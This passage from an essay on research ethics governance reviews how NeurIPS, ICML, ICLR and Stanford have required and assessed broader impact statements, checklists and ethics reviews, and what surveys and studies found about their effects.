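Most of those who had submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one hour. About 84% wrote it with help only from their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that the statements had no effect on the decision about their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess the statements.

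When asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents chose examples. The guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI contained several examples and a set of guiding questions, so either many authors hadn't found it or they wanted examples closer to their own work.

Of the respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% did not. Some felt unqualified, and some theorists found the exercise speculative because their work was so far from any application. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made researchers reflect.

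A survey this small can show that an attitude exists, but not how common it is. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so opponents of the framing could easily be a minority. This sample was self-selected. People with strong opinions probably responded more often, and authors who had barely thought about their statement may not have bothered. Authors who sought outside help had fewer rejections, but there were only about six of them, and Abuhamad and Rheault warn against drawing conclusions from this.

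### Comparing the findings with the predictions

Ashurst and colleagues compared these results with the benefits and harms that Prunkl and colleagues had predicted. They found some evidence of two predicted benefits, reflection and coordination, and of two predicted harms, poor quality and trivialisation.

Their main evidence of reflection is that 90% of papers contained more than an opt-out. But authors had to include the section, so this partly measures compliance. The theorists who passed up their exemption and the survey respondents who found the thinking valuable are better evidence. None of the studies had a comparison group, such as NeurIPS papers from 2019 or papers from a 2020 conference without the rule, in which to count how many papers discussed possible harms. The rule very likely led researchers to write more about harm, given how rarely they had done so before, but it is much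 less clear that it led them to think more about it.

The case for coordination is weaker. The 1,898 statements show which risks many authors recognised, but privacy and bias were well-known concerns by 2020, and policymakers could have learned about them elsewhere. The subjects that authors neglected, such as labour, are probably more informative. Prunkl and colleagues also hoped for more contact with other fields, but the evidence for that is the same six or so respondents who sought outside help.

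The evidence is strongest for poor quality. Researchers who counted words and researchers who read the statements both found that authors favoured benefits, and the readers also found vague and evasive passages. Trivialisation is harder to establish. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that the many very short statements could be a sign of it, but two sentences may be an honest answer for a paper about a theorem. The survey is more relevant, because some respondents saw the rule as a "bureaucratic constraint" and one expected authors to start taking "inspiration" from previous years' papers. These comments also show that some researchers resented the requirement, as predicted, and saw the statement as a box to tick.

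In the survey, academics and industry researchers split in about the same way on the framing, and theorists were evenly divided. This is slight evidence against polarisation along professional lines. The survey did not cover politics, which was the divide Domingos had complained about.

Published statements alone are not enough to test most of the other predictions. Some authors clearly did anticipate risks, but judging how well they did so would require comparing their warnings with what later happened. To find out whether anyone acted on a warning, researchers would have to follow policymakers, companies and the authors' own next projects. Whether statements created false security also depends on their readers. The authors who were certain that their method would have no negative consequences may have misled engineers, but only if engineers read their statements.

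## Why did NeurIPS switch to a checklist, and what followed?

The program chairs for 2021 read the previous year's author survey and listened to the talks at the NeurIPS workshop on broader impacts. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reported that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs replaced the separate broader impact statement with a checklist of questions on reproducibility, limitations, ethics and societal impact. This roughly followed Partnership on AI's advice to prescribe the questions and leave the answers open.

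Ashurst and colleagues record that the checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors answered yes, no or n/a, and could add a short justification. The chairs generally preferred a yes, but they expected some authors to answer no and said this was not grounds for rejection. So an author whose paper didn't discuss any negative impacts could satisfy the rule by answering no.

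Unlike in 2020, authors also had to fit any discussion of harm within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts when using the extra page, but authors could still use it for another experiment.

The chairs told reviewers to reward authors for being open about harm, which at least addressed Hullman's worry that the 2020 rules discouraged candour. NeurIPS also published its ethical criteria, which only the ethics reviewers had seen in 2020. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that they wrote the public version partly because Prunkl and colleagues, among others, had asked for more structure and transparency.

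### Integration or box-ticking?

Prunkl and colleagues had warned that a separate section could make ethics look like a formality. The chairs put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would notice the questions early. Authors could also discuss a risk wherever it fitted best. In a paper on generating faces, for example, they could discuss a skewed dataset next to the experiments that used it.

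A list of yes-or-no questions may be even easier to treat as a formality than a written statement, since authors with nothing to say had to write at least a sentence in 2020 but could type one word in 2021. The checklist also can't help much with research decisions if authors first open it after running their experiments.

Integration made the ethics reviewers' work harder. Bengio and colleagues, who ran the 2021 ethics review, found that the checklist's pointers to relevant passages were not enough, so reviewers had to read whole papers in a short time to judge whether authors had thought about a problem. They wrote that designated sections on negative impacts and limitations make this easier. Although integration may suit authors, a separate section would also help other readers who want to find risks, such as a legislator's adviser looking for warnings.

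### What authors wrote in 2021

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied what authors did once the section was optional. They searched the accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and found that 768 papers, or 32.9%, discussed societal impact. About a fifth of these discussed it only in an appendix.

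In 2020, 90% of papers contained more than an opt-out, but this is not directly comparable with the 2021 figure. Every paper in 2020 had a section to check, while the 2021 figure came from a search for key phrases. Such a search can miss a discussion that uses other words, or count a sentence saying that the work has no societal impact. Liu and colleagues checked for missed discussions by reading 12 of the 1,566 remaining papers and found none, but the sample was small. If 22% of those papers contained a discussion, a sample of 12 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. With that many missed discussions, the true share in 2021 would be nearly half.

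Even half is far below 90%, so authors probably did discuss societal impact less often. It's much harder to say why, because in a single year NeurIPS made the discussion optional, asked only about harm, moved the discussion inside the page limit, and introduced the checklist and the guidelines. Making the discussion optional would probably have lowered the number on its own.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative impacts, 36% discussed positive ones, and some discussed only those. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2%, or five papers, carried one out. If the sample is representative, about 86 of the more than 2,300 accepted papers proposed a way to reduce a harm and about 17 carried one out.

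Some of the remedies were unimpressive. In one of the five papers, the authors worried about the environmental cost of training large models and offered an approximation that needs much less computation, which most researchers would want anyway. Other authors admitted that people could use their algorithm to identify and discriminate against minorities. They wrote that "it should be ensured" that nobody could use it harmfully, but didn't say who should ensure this or how.

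Many authors passed the responsibility to somebody else. Some told practitioners to be careful, and others left the problem to future work. In a paper on clustering, a way of sorting data into groups, the researchers wrote that such methods have potential problems with fairness and privacy, but that they didn't expect their own work to add any. They may well be right, but if every author in a subfield makes the same argument, nobody deals with the shared problem.

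### Who gets flagged?

In 2021, NeurIPS expanded its ethics review, recruiting 105 ethics reviewers and sending them every flagged paper. Bengio and colleagues report that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The program chairs accepted eight papers on the condition that their authors revise them, and all eight eventually appeared. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

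Liu and colleagues read 96 public ethics reviews of 50 papers and found that reviewers recommended adding text in two-thirds of them and taking steps towards reducing harm in 27%.

Whether a paper reached ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment, NeurIPS sent each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers flagged the first copy of 23 papers and the second copy of 22, but both copies of only three. If the flags had been random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers, and an overlap of three or more would have occurred only about 2% of the time, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a one in seven chance of being flagged by the other.

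Many flags were also mistaken. Some reviewers flagged papers because they thought the results were poorly presented. When two ethics reviewers assessed a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases, and they disagreed in another 26%. Ordinary reviewers missed real problems too. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers on surveillance and papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

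The confusion continued the following year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers but did not specify a type of concern for 115 of them. The organisers had to examine those 115 by hand, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. Reviewers said they needed more information about what the flag was for.

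In 2023 the review form required reviewers in the main track to name an area of concern. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of all submissions with a flag had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77%, and the ethics chairs took the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. This is weak evidence, because the new form also made it harder to flag papers carelessly. The counts are also uncertain, because the 2023 chairs listed 362 flagged main-track papers for 2022 instead of 419.

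### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS still uses the checklist and rejects papers that omit it. In the NeurIPS (2026) template, authors must say whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts", so the question covers benefits again. They now have to justify every answer in a sentence or two, even n/a, though they can still write something empty. NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper. In 2021, both the justification and the publication were optional.

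The guidance is also more specific than in 2020. Authors who improve the quality of image generation can point out that their work could help people make deepfakes. Authors who propose a general method for training neural networks don't need to mention that it would speed up the training of deepfake generators.

The official pages are not entirely consistent. In April 2026, the separate NeurIPS checklist guidelines still asked only about negative impacts. The conference handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) also tells authors to consider negative impacts. It doesn't require a separate section for them, but the discussion must fit within the page limit. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it, although the program chairs can in extreme cases.

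Other conferences have copied both versions of the rule. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language processing, based its checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS 2021. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a rule much closer to the 2020 version. For 2026, it required a separate statement of broader impact that did not count towards the page limit, and referred authors to advice written for NeurIPS 2020.

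ICML also offers a standard statement for work whose impacts are already well established in machine learning. Authors can copy it word for word, declaring that their goal is to advance the field and that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns them that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper.

The ICML text is more accurate than the sentence NeurIPS supplied in 2020, which denied any foreseeable consequence. But it fits almost any paper, and an author can paste it in without considering any impacts. Prunkl and colleagues feared that authors would produce boilerplate, and in this case the organisers supply it. One defence is that the standard text saves everyone time. If most authors use it, readers can easily find those who thought they had something to say.

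ICML requires more of some authors. Its *Research Ethics* requires them to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, though they can leave out speculative uses of general methods. Authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material must address this in the impact statement.

Few of these statements will reach an ethics expert. ICML 2026 had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). That is one reviewer for every 440 papers, about the same ratio as at NeurIPS in 2020.

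### Do authors change their research after a flag?

Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) can also flag a paper for ethics review. ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers, so researchers can follow what authors do next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged submissions. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Over the whole period, 1,857 of the flagged submissions were rejected or withdrawn.

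Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 of these papers. They compared each with the original to see whether the authors had changed the methods or procedures the reviewer objected to.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In 83% of cases, the methods and procedures in question stayed the same. In the other cases, authors made changes such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or removing information that identified people.

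The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the rejection. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three accepted. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. That author compared peer review to a "coin flip". The NeurIPS experiment gives that comparison some support for ethics flags. If an author ignores a flag and submits elsewhere, there is a good chance the next reviewers won't raise it.

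The study misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be the biggest change a flag could cause. Nishi and colleagues found no later version of about three-quarters of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and nobody knows how many of those projects ended because of ethical concerns. The study also doesn't cover accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to satisfy reviewers. Its three interviews are too few to show what authors in general think.

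Another problem is that not every flag calls for a change in methods. In about a third of the flagged papers assessed at NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue, and ethics reviewers often ask only for more discussion. If ICLR's flags are similar, even conscientious authors would often have left their methods alone. The 83% therefore overstates how often authors ignored a good reason to change their research, though it's hard to say by how much.

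Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and that an independent ethics reviewer assess the concern. This would make it harder to escape a valid objection by changing conferences. Authors would also disclose unfounded flags, but the reviewer could dismiss them.

### Review before funding

They also want ethics review to happen while researchers can still change their plans. Stanford University had already tried this with grant applications. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that, under US rules, institutional review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Stanford created a separate board to consider harms to society, and a large AI funding programme at the university withholds grant money until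 researchers have completed the board's review.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, describing the main risks and how the design of the research will reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a system meant to keep students from dropping out, which might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to retain instead of those most at risk. The researchers could bring in a specialist in inclusive education and test whether the system works across different groups. After the funding programme has judged the proposals on merit, a panel from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology reads the statements of the likely winners. The panel can point out new risks, suggest collaborators and ask for another round of review before it makes a recommendation.

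The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. All the large proposals and 29% of the smaller ones went through at least one round of feedback. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. They also wanted more structure to help them think through the issues.

This 58% isn't directly comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because it reflects what researchers said about their own projects, while the ICLR figure reflects what outsiders could see in papers. An "influence" on a design could be quite small, and researchers may be polite about a process that their funding depends on. Still, early review probably helps, since an applicant can easily choose another dataset or add a collaborator. The British nanoscience applicants were also asked early, but they felt out of their depth and had no panel like Stanford's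 to help them.

Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* still required a one-page statement for the programme's review. But a panel that discusses 41 proposals in a year could not review the tens of thousands of papers that conferences receive, so many universities and funders would have to set up their own panels. Research that doesn't depend on a grant would also escape this kind of review, so companies would need internal boards, as Microsoft has had since 2013.
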